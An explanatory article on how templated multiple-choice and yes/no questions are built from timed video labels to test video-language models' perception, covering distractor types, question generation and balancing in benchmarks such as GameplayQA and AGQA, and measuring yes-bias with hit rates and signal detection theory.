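# Templated multiple-choice questions for testing whether video-language models perceive actions, states and objects

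## What a templated video question is

A templated video question is a test question that a program writes by inserting a description of something in a video into a fixed sentence. Researchers produce thousands, sometimes millions, of these questions to measure what video-language models perceive. These are AI models that take in video and text and answer in text. For example, if someone has noted that a man picks up a cup in a clip, a program can turn that note into "Did the man pick up a cup?", and the researchers already know the right answer from the note.

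Perception here means recognizing what people did, what condition they were in, which objects were in view, and when. Errors about these things matter more when a model's answers guide a system's actions. In *GameplayQA*, a benchmark of questions about multiplayer video games, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say they test these models because autonomous agents in robotics and virtual worlds now use them as "perceptual backbones."

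### How a model receives video

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, normally one for each word or piece of a word. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two components that developers put in front of the language model to add video to this sequence. An encoder turns frames or short clips into numerical features, and a connector converts those features into vectors that the language model can process alongside the question. The sequence has a maximum length and must also hold the question and answer, so systems sample frames or compress them. Wu, Luo and colleagues warn that heavy compression can remove brief events and small objects.

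Whoever runs a test has to decide how much video to give each model. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models the whole video file, which is called native video input. They gave OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and several others one frame per second, up to 32 frames. For videos longer than 32 seconds, they generally spaced the 32 frames evenly over the whole length. A 12-second clip loses little this way. In a two-minute video, the frames are almost four seconds apart, so a one-second action will fall between frames roughly three times in four. A wrong answer about that action may then reflect the sampling rather than the model.

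### Labels, and one clip to use throughout

Templated questions are built from labels. Each label is a short description of one action, state, object or event, with its start and end time in the video. The table below gives the labels for an invented 12-second clip from a first-person shooting game, in which the camera shows what the player's character sees.

| Description | Type | Time |
|---|---|---|
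| player crouches behind a wall | action | 0–2 s |
| player reloads a rifle | action | 2–5 s |
| player climbs a ladder | action | 7–11 s |
| player's health is low | state | 0–8 s |
| a ladder is visible | object | 6–12 s |
| teammate throws a grenade | action | 8–9 s |
| an explosion occurs | event | 9–10 s |
| player opens a crate | false description | never |

An action is something a person or character does. A state is a condition someone is in, such as low health. An object is a thing in the scene, and an event is something that happens in the surroundings, such as an explosion or a notice on the screen. Labels can overlap in time. For example, the player's health stays low while the player crouches, reloads and starts up the ladder. Although the teammate's grenade causes the explosion, the throw is labeled as an action and the explosion as an event.

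The types are less distinct than the table suggests. "Holding a rifle" could be an action, since the player's hands are doing it, or a state, since nothing changes while it lasts. Benchmarks classify holding differently. *MarioQA* (Mun, Seo and colleagues, 2016), which uses Super Mario footage, counts "hold" among its eleven kinds of event and keeps "state" for things like Mario's current form. *AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021), which uses videos of everyday indoor activities, treats "holding a bottle" as an action and "holding" as a relationship between a person and an object. Wang and colleagues list the equipped weapon as a state in their paper, but the University of Southern California's *GameplayQA* project page puts a sample question about which weapon the player is currently holding under the player's actions.

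Each of these choices is defensible, but the type determines which sentence the program uses ("Did the player perform the action ...?" or "Can you describe the player's state as ...?") and where the result goes in the score report. Across all the models they tested, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 56.5 percent for the player's own actions and 61.0 percent for the player's own states. Moving every "holding" label from one type to the other would shift both figures without any change in the models. Comparing "action recognition" across two benchmarks therefore requires knowing what each builder called an action.

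### From labels to finished questions

A template is a fixed question sentence with slots that a program fills from labels. Once the program has filled the slots and attached the answer options and the correct answer, the result is an item. The wrong options are distractors. In a yes/no item there are no wrong options of that kind, so the distractor is a false description placed in the question itself. These are four items from the invented clip, one for each of the main forms:

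| Form | Question | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did the player perform the action "opens a crate"? | yes; no | no |
| Identification | Which of these actions did the player perform? | opens a crate; reloads a rifle; throws a grenade; reloads a pistol | reloads a rifle |
| Absence | Which of these actions did the player NOT perform? | climbs a ladder; opens a crate; crouches behind a wall; reloads a rifle | opens a crate |
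| Cross-reference | When the explosion occurred, which of these actions did the player perform? | crouches behind a wall; reloads a rifle; climbs a ladder; opens a crate | climbs a ladder |

An existence question asks, yes or no, whether one described thing occurred. An identification question asks which listed option occurred, and an absence question asks which did not. A cross-reference question uses one label, or a time range, to pick out a moment and asks about another label at that moment. It can take any of the other three forms, and the example in the table is an identification question.

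These items reuse the same few descriptions as right and wrong answers. "Reloads a rifle" is the right answer to the identification question. It is wrong in the absence question because the action happened, and wrong in the cross-reference question because it happened too early. "Throws a grenade" is a distractor because the teammate did it.

A score on such items means little without the chance level, which is the average score expected from random guessing. For a single item, the chance level is one divided by the number of options, and for a set of items it is the average across them. The existence item above has a chance level of 50 percent and the other three have 25 percent each, so the chance level for all four is 31.25 percent. GameplayQA also mixes yes/no and multiple-choice items, so a score of 50 percent is respectable on its multiple-choice questions but no better than guessing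 on its yes/no questions.

Random guessing is not the only way to score without perceiving anything. In a blind test, researchers give the model the question and the options but no video. If the score stays well above chance, the items contain answer-pattern shortcuts: regularities in the questions, options or answers that lead to the right answer without the video. (On GameplayQA, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 62.7 percent with the video and 29.4 percent without.)

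### Why builders use templates

Builders accept the awkward wording of templated questions mainly because the answers follow from a clip's labels. The labels of the invented clip establish that "opens a crate" is the right answer to the absence question, so no one has to judge it. Wrong labels can produce wrong answers. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people check samples of their questions, the checkers agreed with 86.02 percent of the answers.

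Templates can produce many questions from a short clip. The seven true labels of the twelve-second clip overlap in nine pairs, and either label in a pair can fix the moment for a question about the other, which gives 18 cross-reference questions even without varying the distractors. AGQA used 28 small programs and 269 sentence patterns to generate 192 million question-answer pairs from 9,600 videos, or about 20,000 per video. The human labour shifts to labelling, which took Wang and colleagues' annotators 25 to 35 minutes for a 30-second clip.

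Control over what varies between questions is perhaps the most valuable benefit of templates, and the easiest to overstate. "Did the teammate throw a grenade?" and "Did the player throw a grenade?" differ in one word and have different correct answers. A model that answers yes to both has either detected the grenade but not who threw it, or answers yes to everything, which further questions can check. A single question can't separate such causes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make this criticism of a question about what a bear does after sitting, which a model might get wrong because it failed to find the bear, recognise sitting, or follow the word "after". That question comes from a benchmark that itself used templates, so templates alone are not enough to diagnose an error. Diagnosis requires sets of questions that differ in one known respect, which templates make easy to produce.

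People who write their own questions use more natural language and ask about things that no label covers. But Mun and colleagues chose templates because annotators who invent questions do not keep to a set level of difficulty. They also cite an earlier film benchmark whose question writers worked from plot summaries without watching the films. A question about how long a character spends in prison, for example, tests knowledge of the story more than visual perception. A benchmark may benefit from both kinds of question. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the wording simple in the main set of *STAR*, a benchmark from 2021, to isolate visual reasoning, and added a separate set of harder, human-written questions.

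A language model can also write fluent questions quickly from the footage, but the answer key then depends on what that model perceived, and perception is the ability the questions are meant to test. GameplayQA gives some indication of how much this matters. Gemini 3 Pro drafted its labels, and human annotators accepted only 26.2 percent of the drafts unchanged.

### How the method developed

Two benchmarks presented at conferences in 2017 already had the main features of templated video questions. For *TGIF-QA* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2017), 595 paid online workers watched short animated GIFs and recorded who repeated which action and how often, or what changed from one state to another. "State" was used broadly enough that a switch from running to standing counted. A program put these entries into templates such as "What does the [subject] do before [next state]?" and, for the multiple-choice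 tasks, picked four distractors by measuring how similar phrases were. MarioQA needed no human labelling of the footage because the game's log recorded every event. A program removed one part of a logged event and generated a question asking for it. For example, it turned a record that Mario killed a certain enemy by stomping into a question about which enemy he killed that way. MarioQA's questions had no listed options.

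AGQA and STAR, both from 2021, applied the approach to videos of real people indoors. Both used the same collection of videos of daily activities, in which earlier researchers had marked when each action began and ended and which objects people touched or stood near. The builders arranged these annotations as graphs and wrote small programs that filled in a question template and computed the answer from the graph. AGQA's questions had open answers or two alternatives. Some biases survived, so Grunde-McLaughlin (2022) balanced the answers more strictly in *AGQA 2.0*. STAR's questions had four options. One distractor came from the same situation, one came from another video, and one was chosen because it was a frequent answer. *EgoTaskQA* (Jia, Lei and colleagues, 2022) used first-person recordings of household tasks. Annotators described the state of each changing object before and after every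 action, so the programs could generate questions about what an action had changed or what would have failed without it. The team generated 368,000 questions and kept 40,000.

*MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the template method more loosely. It reused the annotations of eleven public datasets, including STAR. Where a dataset had no multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT wrote the question, but for most tasks the options still came directly from the annotations. For one task, the options were the correct action, its opposite and "not sure". Questions had three to five options, so random guessing would be right 20 to 33 percent of the time. *GameplayQA* (2026) returned to full templates. It used footage from nine games, some of it showing one match from several players' viewpoints at once. Annotators checked and corrected timed labels for the player, other characters and the game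 world, and a program combined the labels into questions.

GameplayQA has far fewer items than AGQA (2,365 compared with 192 million), mostly because it serves a different purpose. TGIF-QA, AGQA, STAR and EgoTaskQA set aside most of their data for training models and use the rest for testing. GameplayQA and MVBench, which has 4,000 items, are for testing existing models, and a few thousand sound questions are enough for that.

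## How questions are generated from annotated video

Before the program runs, people determine what happened in a video and when, and much of a templated question's quality depends on this work. Wang and colleagues took GameplayQA's footage from YouTube, Twitch and existing datasets. For three of the nine games, they used several players' recordings of the same match. Where no dataset supplied these, they searched for streamers who had played together and lined up the recordings by hand.

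### Six tracks of labels

Annotators describe each video on a timeline with six parallel tracks, two each for the player, other characters and the surroundings.

| Track | In the invented clip | Labels in GameplayQA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own actions | crouches, reloads, climbs | 658 | 24.3% |
| Player's own states | health is low | 729 | 26.9% |
| Others' actions | teammate throws a grenade | 160 | 5.9% |
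| Others' states | none | 190 | 7.0% |
| World objects | a ladder is visible | 555 | 20.5% |
| World events | an explosion occurs | 417 | 15.4% |

The program relies on labels that overlap in time, either across tracks or within one. To answer "When the explosion occurred, what did the player do?" it only has to look up which labels overlap with the explosion.

The 2,709 true labels cover 2,219 seconds of footage, or about 1.22 labels a second. The invented clip has seven labels in twelve seconds, less than half that rate. Wang and colleagues call this rate decision density, which is slightly misleading because a fifth of the labels are objects, such as a crate in a corner, rather than decisions. The player's actions account for about 0.30 labels a second. The rate also depends on how finely annotators divide events. An annotator who writes "takes out the magazine", "inserts a magazine" and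 "pulls the bolt" where another writes "reloads a rifle" triples the count for the same footage. Comparisons are safer when the labels follow a single protocol. When Wang and colleagues applied their procedure to dashcam videos of collisions and to recordings of people building Lego together, they got 0.50 labels a second.

### Drafts by a model, corrections by people

Gemini 3 Pro drafted 3,632 labels and 1,678 false descriptions to serve as distractors. Four graduate students then checked whether each label described something that had happened, had the right start and end times, and was assigned to the right track. They deleted 31.1 percent of the drafts, edited 42.7 percent and left 26.2 percent unchanged. Of the edited labels, 61.9 percent needed new wording and 42.2 percent needed new times, with some needing both. The students also added labels for things the model had missed, which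 make up 7.6 percent of the final set of 2,709. A separate annotator then reviewed everything and adjusted about 12 percent of the labels.

The 7.6 percent may mean that the model missed little, or that people checking a list of drafts catch wrong entries more readily than they notice missing ones. Having annotators label a few of the same videos without drafts could have shown which explanation is right, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. Missing labels matter because the generator often has to treat anything without a label as something that did not happen.

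Annotators could sometimes keep Gemini's incorrect drafts as distractors, such as a sentence describing the player opening a crate when the player never did. Such mistakes probably make good wrong options, since at least one capable model has already made them. The final set contains 1,586 false descriptions.

### The generator

Wang and colleagues' program works through combinations of five settings: how many videos the question covers, what part of them it refers to, which track the answer comes from, what kind of distractor it uses, and which form the question takes. For each combination it picks a true label as the answer and fills the remaining options from a pool of distractors. For an identification question, the procedure amounts to something like this:

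```
choose a template (this fixes which track the answer comes from)
choose the window: the whole clip, a time range, or the span of another label
choose the answer: a label on that track that overlaps the window
draw three distractors from the pools
if exactly one of the four options is right for this window:
    shuffle the options and save the item
otherwise:
    discard it
```

Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of finished questions to see whether each had a single right option, but they do not describe such a check as part of their program. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one into AGQA's generator, which drops the question "What were they holding?" if a person in the video holds two things.

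Suppose the program picks a template about the player's actions and uses the explosion as its reference. The window is then 9 to 10 seconds. The only player action that overlaps it is climbing the ladder (7 to 11 seconds), so that becomes the answer. The program draws "crouches behind a wall", "reloads a rifle" and "opens a crate" from the pools for the other three options. The crouching ended at 2 seconds, the reloading at 5, and the player never opened a crate. Exactly one option is right, so the program shuffles the four and saves the item.

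If the words "When the explosion occurred" are removed and the four options stay the same, the question covers the full twelve seconds. The player crouched, reloaded and climbed in that time, so three of the four options are correct and the program has to discard the item.

The other question forms need small changes. An existence question needs only one description. For an absence question, the program takes the answer from the false descriptions and the wrong options from the true ones.

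### Five kinds of distractor

A distractor must be both believable and false. Falsehood is hard to guarantee because the same sentence can be false for one question and true for another. Wang and colleagues sort distractors by their relation to what happened in the video. They state the conditions for lexical and scene distractors, and the other conditions in the table follow from their definitions. All the examples are wrong answers to the question of what the player did when the explosion occurred.

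| Kind | What it describes | When it is false | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | a variant of the right answer, with an opposite, a changed attribute or a changed subject | it does not happen within the window | climbs down a ladder |
| Scene | something plausible that never took place | it happens nowhere in the video | opens a crate |
| Temporal | something that happened at another time | it does not also happen within the window | reloads a rifle |
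| Role | something another character did | the character in the question did not do it too | throws a grenade |
| Cross-video | something from another player's recording of the match | it is not also true of the video in question | runs for cover (from the teammate's recording) |

Questions about why a player did something also use another kind of wrong answer, a plausible but incorrect motive. Whether a motive is false cannot be determined from a timeline.

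If a question covers the time from *a* to *b*, a label that runs from *s* to *e* is a safe temporal distractor only if it ends before the window opens (*e* ≤ *a*) or starts after the window closes (*s* ≥ *b*). For a question about the whole invented clip, *a* is 0 and *b* is 12. Every label lies between those times, so none meets the condition. A temporal distractor is therefore always a right answer to a whole-clip identification question.

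Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Enhancing Localized Reasoning for Long Video Understanding via Efficient Segment-to-Video Supervision*. They asked a model to write questions about short segments of long videos, as training material for other models. A question with one answer in its segment can have several in the full video, so they added the segment's time to the instructions.

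A wrong timestamp has to fall far enough outside the annotated window to be clearly wrong. *Long Time No See* (2026), a benchmark about objects that have gone out of sight, uses four wrong timestamps, set 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 7 to 30 seconds from the right one. The nearest makes a demanding test, but only if the annotators placed the event to within a second or so. GameplayQA's annotators moved the start or end of about 18 percent of drafted labels, which gives some idea of how often a first attempt misses. AGQA leaves a wide margin by comparing the lengths of two actions only when they differ by more than seven seconds.

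Lexical distractors are risky to reuse, because they only have to be false within their own stretch of video. In the invented clip, "player's health is full", the opposite of "player's health is low", is false for the first eight seconds. The low-health label ends there, presumably because the player recovers, so the distractor may well be true for the last four seconds. It could be used in a question about the reloading but not in one about the whole clip.

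The types of distractor also overlap. "Player throws a grenade" is a role distractor because the teammate threw it, but changing the subject is also one of the listed ways to make a lexical distractor. If a model accepts the sentence, the error may count as confusing characters or as misreading words, depending on which pool the sentence came from.

Cross-video distractors can be correct by accident when the videos come from players in the same match, who may see the same events. Wang and colleagues show an example from the game *Arc Raiders* in which three recordings capture the same explosion in the sky. "An explosion occurs", taken from one recording and intended as a wrong option for another, would be correct.

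People wrote or checked the lexical and scene distractors one by one. The program generates the other kinds from the true labels, so its reliability depends on how complete those labels are. Even careful annotators leave out what seems obvious. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a person in their source annotations could be labelled as carrying an object but not as touching it. Their program then produced the question "Were they touching the object they were carrying?" with the answer "no". They gave the program a list of implications, so that carrying implies holding and touching. They also stopped it from asking about things that are nearly always true and seldom labelled, such as wearing clothes.

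To keep false descriptions believable, AGQA's program generates questions about an action that did not happen only if its verb or its object appeared in the video. If someone opened a door, the program can generate a question about whether they opened a refrigerator or fixed a door, but not whether they washed a window. *HD-EPIC* (2025), a set of densely annotated first-person kitchen videos with 30 question patterns, takes its wrong options from elsewhere in the collection. For a question about how someone carried out an action, the wrong options describe other performances of the same action. These options are realistic because they describe things that happened, but some could also be true of the video in question.

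A pool can also contain too few wrong answers, or none. The invented clip, for example, has no labels for other characters' states. In *Long Time No See*, some kitchens have so few labelled counters that a question about where an object lies gets only three options, while other such questions get up to six. The chance level for this question type, 22.7 percent, is therefore an average.

### From 399,214 candidates to 2,365 questions

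GameplayQA's generator turned 2,709 true labels into 399,214 candidate questions, or about 147 per label. The total is this high because questions can combine labels, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of labels. The number of single-label questions grows only in proportion to the labels. Some questions refer to one label and ask about another that overlaps it in time, and doubling the labels in every second of footage produces roughly four times as many overlapping pairs. Ordering questions combine several labels. Each additional recording of the same match also adds pairs, since a label on any of the six tracks in one video can identify the moment for a question about any of the six in another. Varying the distractors can multiply the total again, as a pool of ten false descriptions contains 120 different sets of three.

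Even in the small dashcam and Lego test, which used four videos totaling 113 seconds and about 57 labels, the program produced 5,463 candidate questions. The only change to the templates was to replace "player" with "driver" or "person". Wang and colleagues kept 213 of the questions.

Wang and colleagues sampled about 4,000 candidate questions for GameplayQA to cover the categories more evenly. Without this downsampling, four types would have dominated: questions that refer from one label to another within a video, those that do so across videos, those that give a time range, and those about order. The overall score would then have mostly measured how well a model relates things in time, and would have reflected very little of its ability to recognise objects such as a crate. Quality checks, which included removing questions a model could answer from the text alone, reduced the set to 2,365.

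The categories still differ greatly in size, from 423 questions on cross-references within one video to 29 on counting static objects. Pooling all the questions into an overall score gives the larger category nearly fifteen times the weight of the smaller, which can change which model ranks higher. On Wang and colleagues' pooled scores, GPT-5 mini beats Qwen3 VL 30B, an open model from Alibaba, by 62.7 percent to 60.8. If the fifteen categories count equally, their published figures put Qwen ahead by 62.4 to 60.2. The reversal comes from two counting categories that have only 104 questions between them, and Qwen is far better at both.

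It isn't clear which average is better. With equal weights, a category doesn't count for more just because the generator produced more questions for it. But a category with only 29 questions then makes up a fifteenth of the result, and a single answer moves that category's score by more than three points. *Never Look Back* (2026), a study of how models can remember where objects are, reports both averages on HD-EPIC's questions. It warns against comparing its pooled scores with those in the HD-EPIC paper, which are averaged over question patterns.

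HD-EPIC also generates only 26,650 questions from its labels, although it estimates that the same patterns could yield up to 100,000. Part of the reason is cost, since researchers have to pay for every question they put to a commercial model.

### Balancing the answers

A set of questions can cover its categories evenly and still have far more of one answer than another. In GameplayQA, the generator can turn one existence question into a true version and four false ones, each with a different type of distractor (lexical, scene, temporal or role). If a benchmark used all five every time, a model that always answered "no" would score 80 percent on these questions. Wang and colleagues describe balancing the categories but do not mention balancing yes and no answers.

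The usual way to balance a question set is to delete questions, as in AGQA. Before balancing, about 95 percent of its 192 million questions were yes-or-no questions, and only about 1 percent were open questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first evened out the answers within groups of questions on the same subject. Where a question had two possible answers, they deleted examples of the more common one until both were equally frequent. Among questions on whether someone lay first on a bed or on the floor, for example, each answer had to be right equally often. For open questions, they deleted examples of the most frequent answers until the most common fifth of answers accounted for no more than 30 percent of the questions. In a second round of deletion, they evened out the question forms, so that open questions made up about half the set. About 3.9 million questions, or 2 percent, remained.

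Choosing the groups of questions within which to balance the answers is difficult. AGQA put the question "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" into a group about holding dishes, and made half of that group's answers "yes". But someone who is about to open a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, and so is more likely than usual to be holding a dish. A model could therefore use the mention of the refrigerator to help guess the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin reports that a model trained and tested on the questions without video got 72.12 percent of the existence questions right, although exactly half the answers were "yes". AGQA 2.0 used narrower groups, so that holding a dish before opening the refrigerator became its own group, and the text-only score fell to 50.10 percent.

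Balancing answers within narrow groups removes many questions, because a group in which every answer is the same must be dropped entirely. AGQA 2.0 still has 2.27 million questions after balancing. In a benchmark of GameplayQA's size, most groups that narrow would hold only one or two questions, too few to balance. Testing each question on a model without the video, as Wang and colleagues did, is more practical at that scale.

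### Fixed templates and templates that a model fills

In GameplayQA, a language model helps with the labels and may reword the finished questions, but a fixed program determines what each question asks and which option is correct. Some other benchmarks have used a model for those last two steps too.

The benefit of using a language model is clearest when the labels don't contain the answer. In *Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos*, Guo and Kong (2026) wanted questions about how objects change during tasks such as cooking and assembly. They gave the model Qwen3.5 a list of the actions, descriptions of the objects, a few frames and templates such as "How does the [OBJECT] change from [ACTION A] to [ACTION B]?" A fixed program could fill those slots with "tuna mixture" and two actions, but it could not answer that the mixture started loose,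 became cohesive and ended up rolled in lettuce leaves unless an annotator had recorded each of those states. The model can also adjust a sentence when a phrase fits badly, whereas a fixed program inserts any phrase of the right type.

The drawback is that the drafts need more checking. Guo and Kong discarded about 30 percent of them, some 4,500, because a language model could answer them well without seeing the video. A second model then compared the remaining answers with the footage, and students verified or corrected them.

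Zhang and colleagues let their model write questions freely or follow supplied templates, then had a model from another developer answer each question again. The two models' answers agreed on 86.7 percent of the questions, and the team dropped the rest. When the team inspected 500 of the final questions by hand, 93.0 percent passed. Agreement between models is useful evidence that an answer is correct, though both may overlook the same brief event. The team was also making training data, where a 7 percent failure rate is easier to accept than in a test.

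Fixed templates are not clearly more reliable. Reviewers flagged 8 percent of a sample of 120 GameplayQA questions as faulty. This figure and the earlier one come from different checks on different material, so they can't show which method produces fewer faulty questions, but they don't support the idea that templates guarantee sound questions.

When a fixed program generates the questions, someone can trace the faults in them. Wang and colleagues argue that because their generator is deterministic, perfect labels would give perfect questions, but the templates and rules must also be right, and AGQA had mistakes in both. One of its programs used the word "forward" where it needed "backward". Another problem was the question "Did they hold a blanket before looking out of the window?" when the person held the blanket throughout. The answer was "yes" if the program looked for earlier frames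 with a held blanket, and "no" if it treated holding as an action that had to finish first. Such a fault can spoil thousands of questions, but one correction repairs them all. When a model misreads a scene while writing a question, the fault may occur only once, and a reviewer has to check that question to find it.

Wrong options are perhaps the riskiest part of a question to have a model write. *MMOU* (2026), a benchmark of long real-world videos, prompts a model for ten options per question: the right answer, four that misapply real details from the video, and five with invented details. The misapplied details resemble temporal and role distractors, and the invented ones resemble scene distractors. But the prompt has the model take the real details from a written caption, so no start and end times guarantee that the options are false.

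*EGOSTREAM* (2026), a benchmark of memory for first-person video, used Gemini 3.1 to write three wrong answers to each question, showing it the right answer only for the first. This plausibly prevents a shortcut, because if all three were variations on the right answer, a test-taker could pick the option that had most in common with the others. But a model that hasn't seen the right answer may write it by accident, so the later filtering is important.

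In *PerceptionLM*, Cho, Madotto and colleagues (2025) had models write questions and draft answers about short clips. People then watched each clip and confirmed or replaced the answer. The method produced 2.4 million question-answer pairs for training, but it gives up the control that templates offer. Because the models chose what to ask, two questions differ in a single known respect only by chance.

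For a test of perception, it makes more sense to derive the answer and the options from labels and use a model only for the wording. *MedHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of full-length medical videos, comes close to this. It generated each question from expert annotations, used nearby events and clinically plausible alternatives to strengthen the distractors, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the questions in direct language. People then checked every item, including whether the evidence in the video supported the answer, which was feasible because the benchmark has only 1,253 questions.

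## Existence questions and the tendency to say yes

Existence questions ask whether one description is true of a video. Wang and colleagues use six templates for these questions, one for each track of labels. The templates use the term "POV player" for the player whose point of view the video shows, which appears as "player" in the table.

| Subject of the description | Template |
|---|---|
| Player's action | Did the player perform the action: "..."? |
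| Player's state | Can you describe the player's state as: "..."? |
| Another character's action | Did the [character] perform the action: "..."? |
| Another character's state | Can you describe the [character]'s state as: "..."? |
| Object | Did the object "..." appear in the video? |
| Event | Did the event "..." occur in the video? |

The program can also limit a question to part of the video, either with a time range ("During [00:09 to 00:10], did the player ...") or with a second label ("At the moment when the event ... occurred, did the player ..."). A question can have a true version and one false version for each kind of distractor, though cross-video distractors apply only when the question spans several recordings.

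The two state templates are the weakest of the six. "Can you describe" is literally about whether a description would be acceptable, which encourages a yes even when the description fits only loosely. The wording also doesn't specify how long the state has to last. In the invented clip, the player's health is low for the first eight of the twelve seconds. If the state can hold for any part of the clip, the right answer to "Can you describe the player's state as: 'health is low'?" is yes, but someone thinking of the end of the clip could reasonably answer no.

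### What a correct yes and a correct no require

To answer yes correctly by watching, a model has to find only one moment that fits every part of the description. For "climbs a ladder", the person climbing must be the player, the direction must be up, and the thing climbed must be a ladder. A correct no takes more work, because the model has to check that no moment in the whole period fits. Someone checking whether the player climbed a ladder can stop watching just after the seventh second, but someone checking whether the player opened a crate has to watch all twelve seconds.

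A model can also get either answer right without doing this work. A model that notices only a ladder may correctly guess that someone climbs it, and one that notices nothing, and therefore answers no, will be right about every false description. Sparse frame sampling therefore does little harm when the description is false, since there is nothing to miss, but when the description is true, a brief action can fall between the sampled frames and lead the model to wrongly answer no.

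A model that correctly answers no when asked whether something is in a video may still answer other questions as though it were there. In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answered no when asked whether a video had a cat in it, but answered as though there were one when asked the cat's breed. They attribute this to developers training these models mostly on questions about things that are in the video. Larger models did better on ordinary questions about videos but showed no real improvement on questions with a false premise.

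### Why accuracy hides yes-bias

Yes-bias is a tendency to say yes to whatever a question proposes. It helps a model on true descriptions and hurts it on false ones, and overall accuracy combines the two effects. They can be measured separately with the hit rate, which is the share of true descriptions to which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate, which is the same share for false descriptions.

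Suppose two models each judge 100 true and 100 false descriptions. Model A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, so it judges 90 of the true descriptions and 60 of the false ones correctly. Model B has rates of 0.75 and 0.25, so it judges 75 of each correctly. Both models score 75 percent, but A answers yes 130 times and B 100 times.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no judgements, separates the ability to tell true from false from the readiness to answer yes. It assumes that each description produces some amount of evidence, with true descriptions producing more on average, and that the judge answers yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence for true and for false descriptions follows two normal curves of equal width, the two rates determine the sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c):

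```
d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
c  = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2
```

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold's signed distance from the midpoint between those centres, and a negative value means the judge tends to say yes.

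For model A, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53, and c is about −0.51. For model B, d′ is about 1.35 and c is 0. So A is better at telling true descriptions from false ones, but it answers yes too readily, which lowers its score. With a neutral threshold and the same sensitivity, A would score about 78 percent.

The two normal curves are a simplification, and a language model's evidence may not follow them. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. But even without the formulas, a reader learns much more from the two rates than from the accuracy alone.

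Accuracy also depends on how many of the descriptions are true. The next table compares the two models with two programs that ignore the video, using two sets of descriptions. Half the descriptions are true in one set and one in five in the other, which is the proportion you get when every question has one true version and four false ones.

| | Accuracy, half true | Accuracy, one in five true | Both answers in a pair right |
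|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 66% | 54% |
| Model B | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| Always yes | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Always no | 50% | 80% | 0% |

In the second set, always answering no beats both models, so readers need to know the share of true descriptions to interpret an accuracy figure for existence questions. Averaging the accuracy on true descriptions with the accuracy on false ones solves this particular problem, because a program that always gives the same answer then scores 50 percent whatever the mix.

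The last column of the table uses a stricter rule from *VELOCITI* (2024), a benchmark of short film clips by Saravanan and colleagues. A model gets credit only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one. Always giving the same answer scores zero, and random guessing scores 25 percent. Assuming that each model's two answers are independent, B scores slightly higher than A. A is more sensitive, but the rule penalises its tendency to answer yes. That penalty seems right if people will rely on the answers as given, but it makes the score less useful for judging what a model can perceive.

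### Evidence from images and video

POPE, a well-known test for yes-bias on still images, asks whether a named object is in a picture. Yifan Li, Yifan Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Half the questions name an object that is there, and the rest name absent objects from three lists. The random list includes any absent object, the popular list includes those common across the whole dataset, and the adversarial list includes those that often appear with things in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate.

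Several of the early models answered yes to almost everything. Performance also tended to fall from the random list to the popular one and again to the adversarial one, so a false-alarm rate depends heavily on which false descriptions the builders choose. POPE reports the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of yes answers that are right. A program that always answers yes scores 67 percent on a balanced set, which makes it look better than it is. POPE also reports the share of all answers that are yes, which clearly shows the problem.

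*VIDHALLUC* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) compares yes/no and multiple-choice questions about the same actions in video. It uses pairs of clips that are similar in meaning but look different. The two clips must score as very similar under an image encoder trained to match pictures with text, and as fairly different under one trained on pictures alone. In one pair, the first clip shows someone skiing and the second shows someone ironing wax onto a ski. The yes/no question "Is the primary action in the video skiing?" is asked about both clips, so the right answer is yes for the first and no for the second. The multiple-choice question has four options: the right action, the action from the other clip, and two plausible actions that GPT-4o generated from a frame.

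This design asks the same yes/no question about both clips, so the wording can't reveal the answer, as it can when each description is used only once. A model that ignores the video and always gives the same answer to the same question will get exactly one of the two right.

Most models did much worse on the yes/no questions. The first two columns of figures below are published scores, and the third is calculated from the first.

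| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Most yes/no answers that could be right, counted singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3% | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| VILA1.5 | 58.5% | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 50.0% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| PLLaVA | 35.3% | 77.0% | 67.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 26.6% | 77.6% | 63.3% |
| Humans | 95.1% | 93.3% | 97.6% |

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of alternatives to compare, which is plausible. A model given both "skiing" and "ironing wax" can pick the better match, whereas a model given only "skiing" needs a threshold for how good a match must be to count as a yes.

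But some of the gap is probably due to scoring. Li and colleagues describe the yes/no score in two ways, one of which counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly for both clips. The low scores fit that description, since a model that always answered yes would get 50 percent if each answer counted separately. A yes/no question would then require two right answers, while a multiple-choice question requires one. The third column shows the highest score each model could have if every answer counted separately. A model reaches this maximum by giving the same answer to both clips whenever it fails, as a model with a strong yes-bias would.

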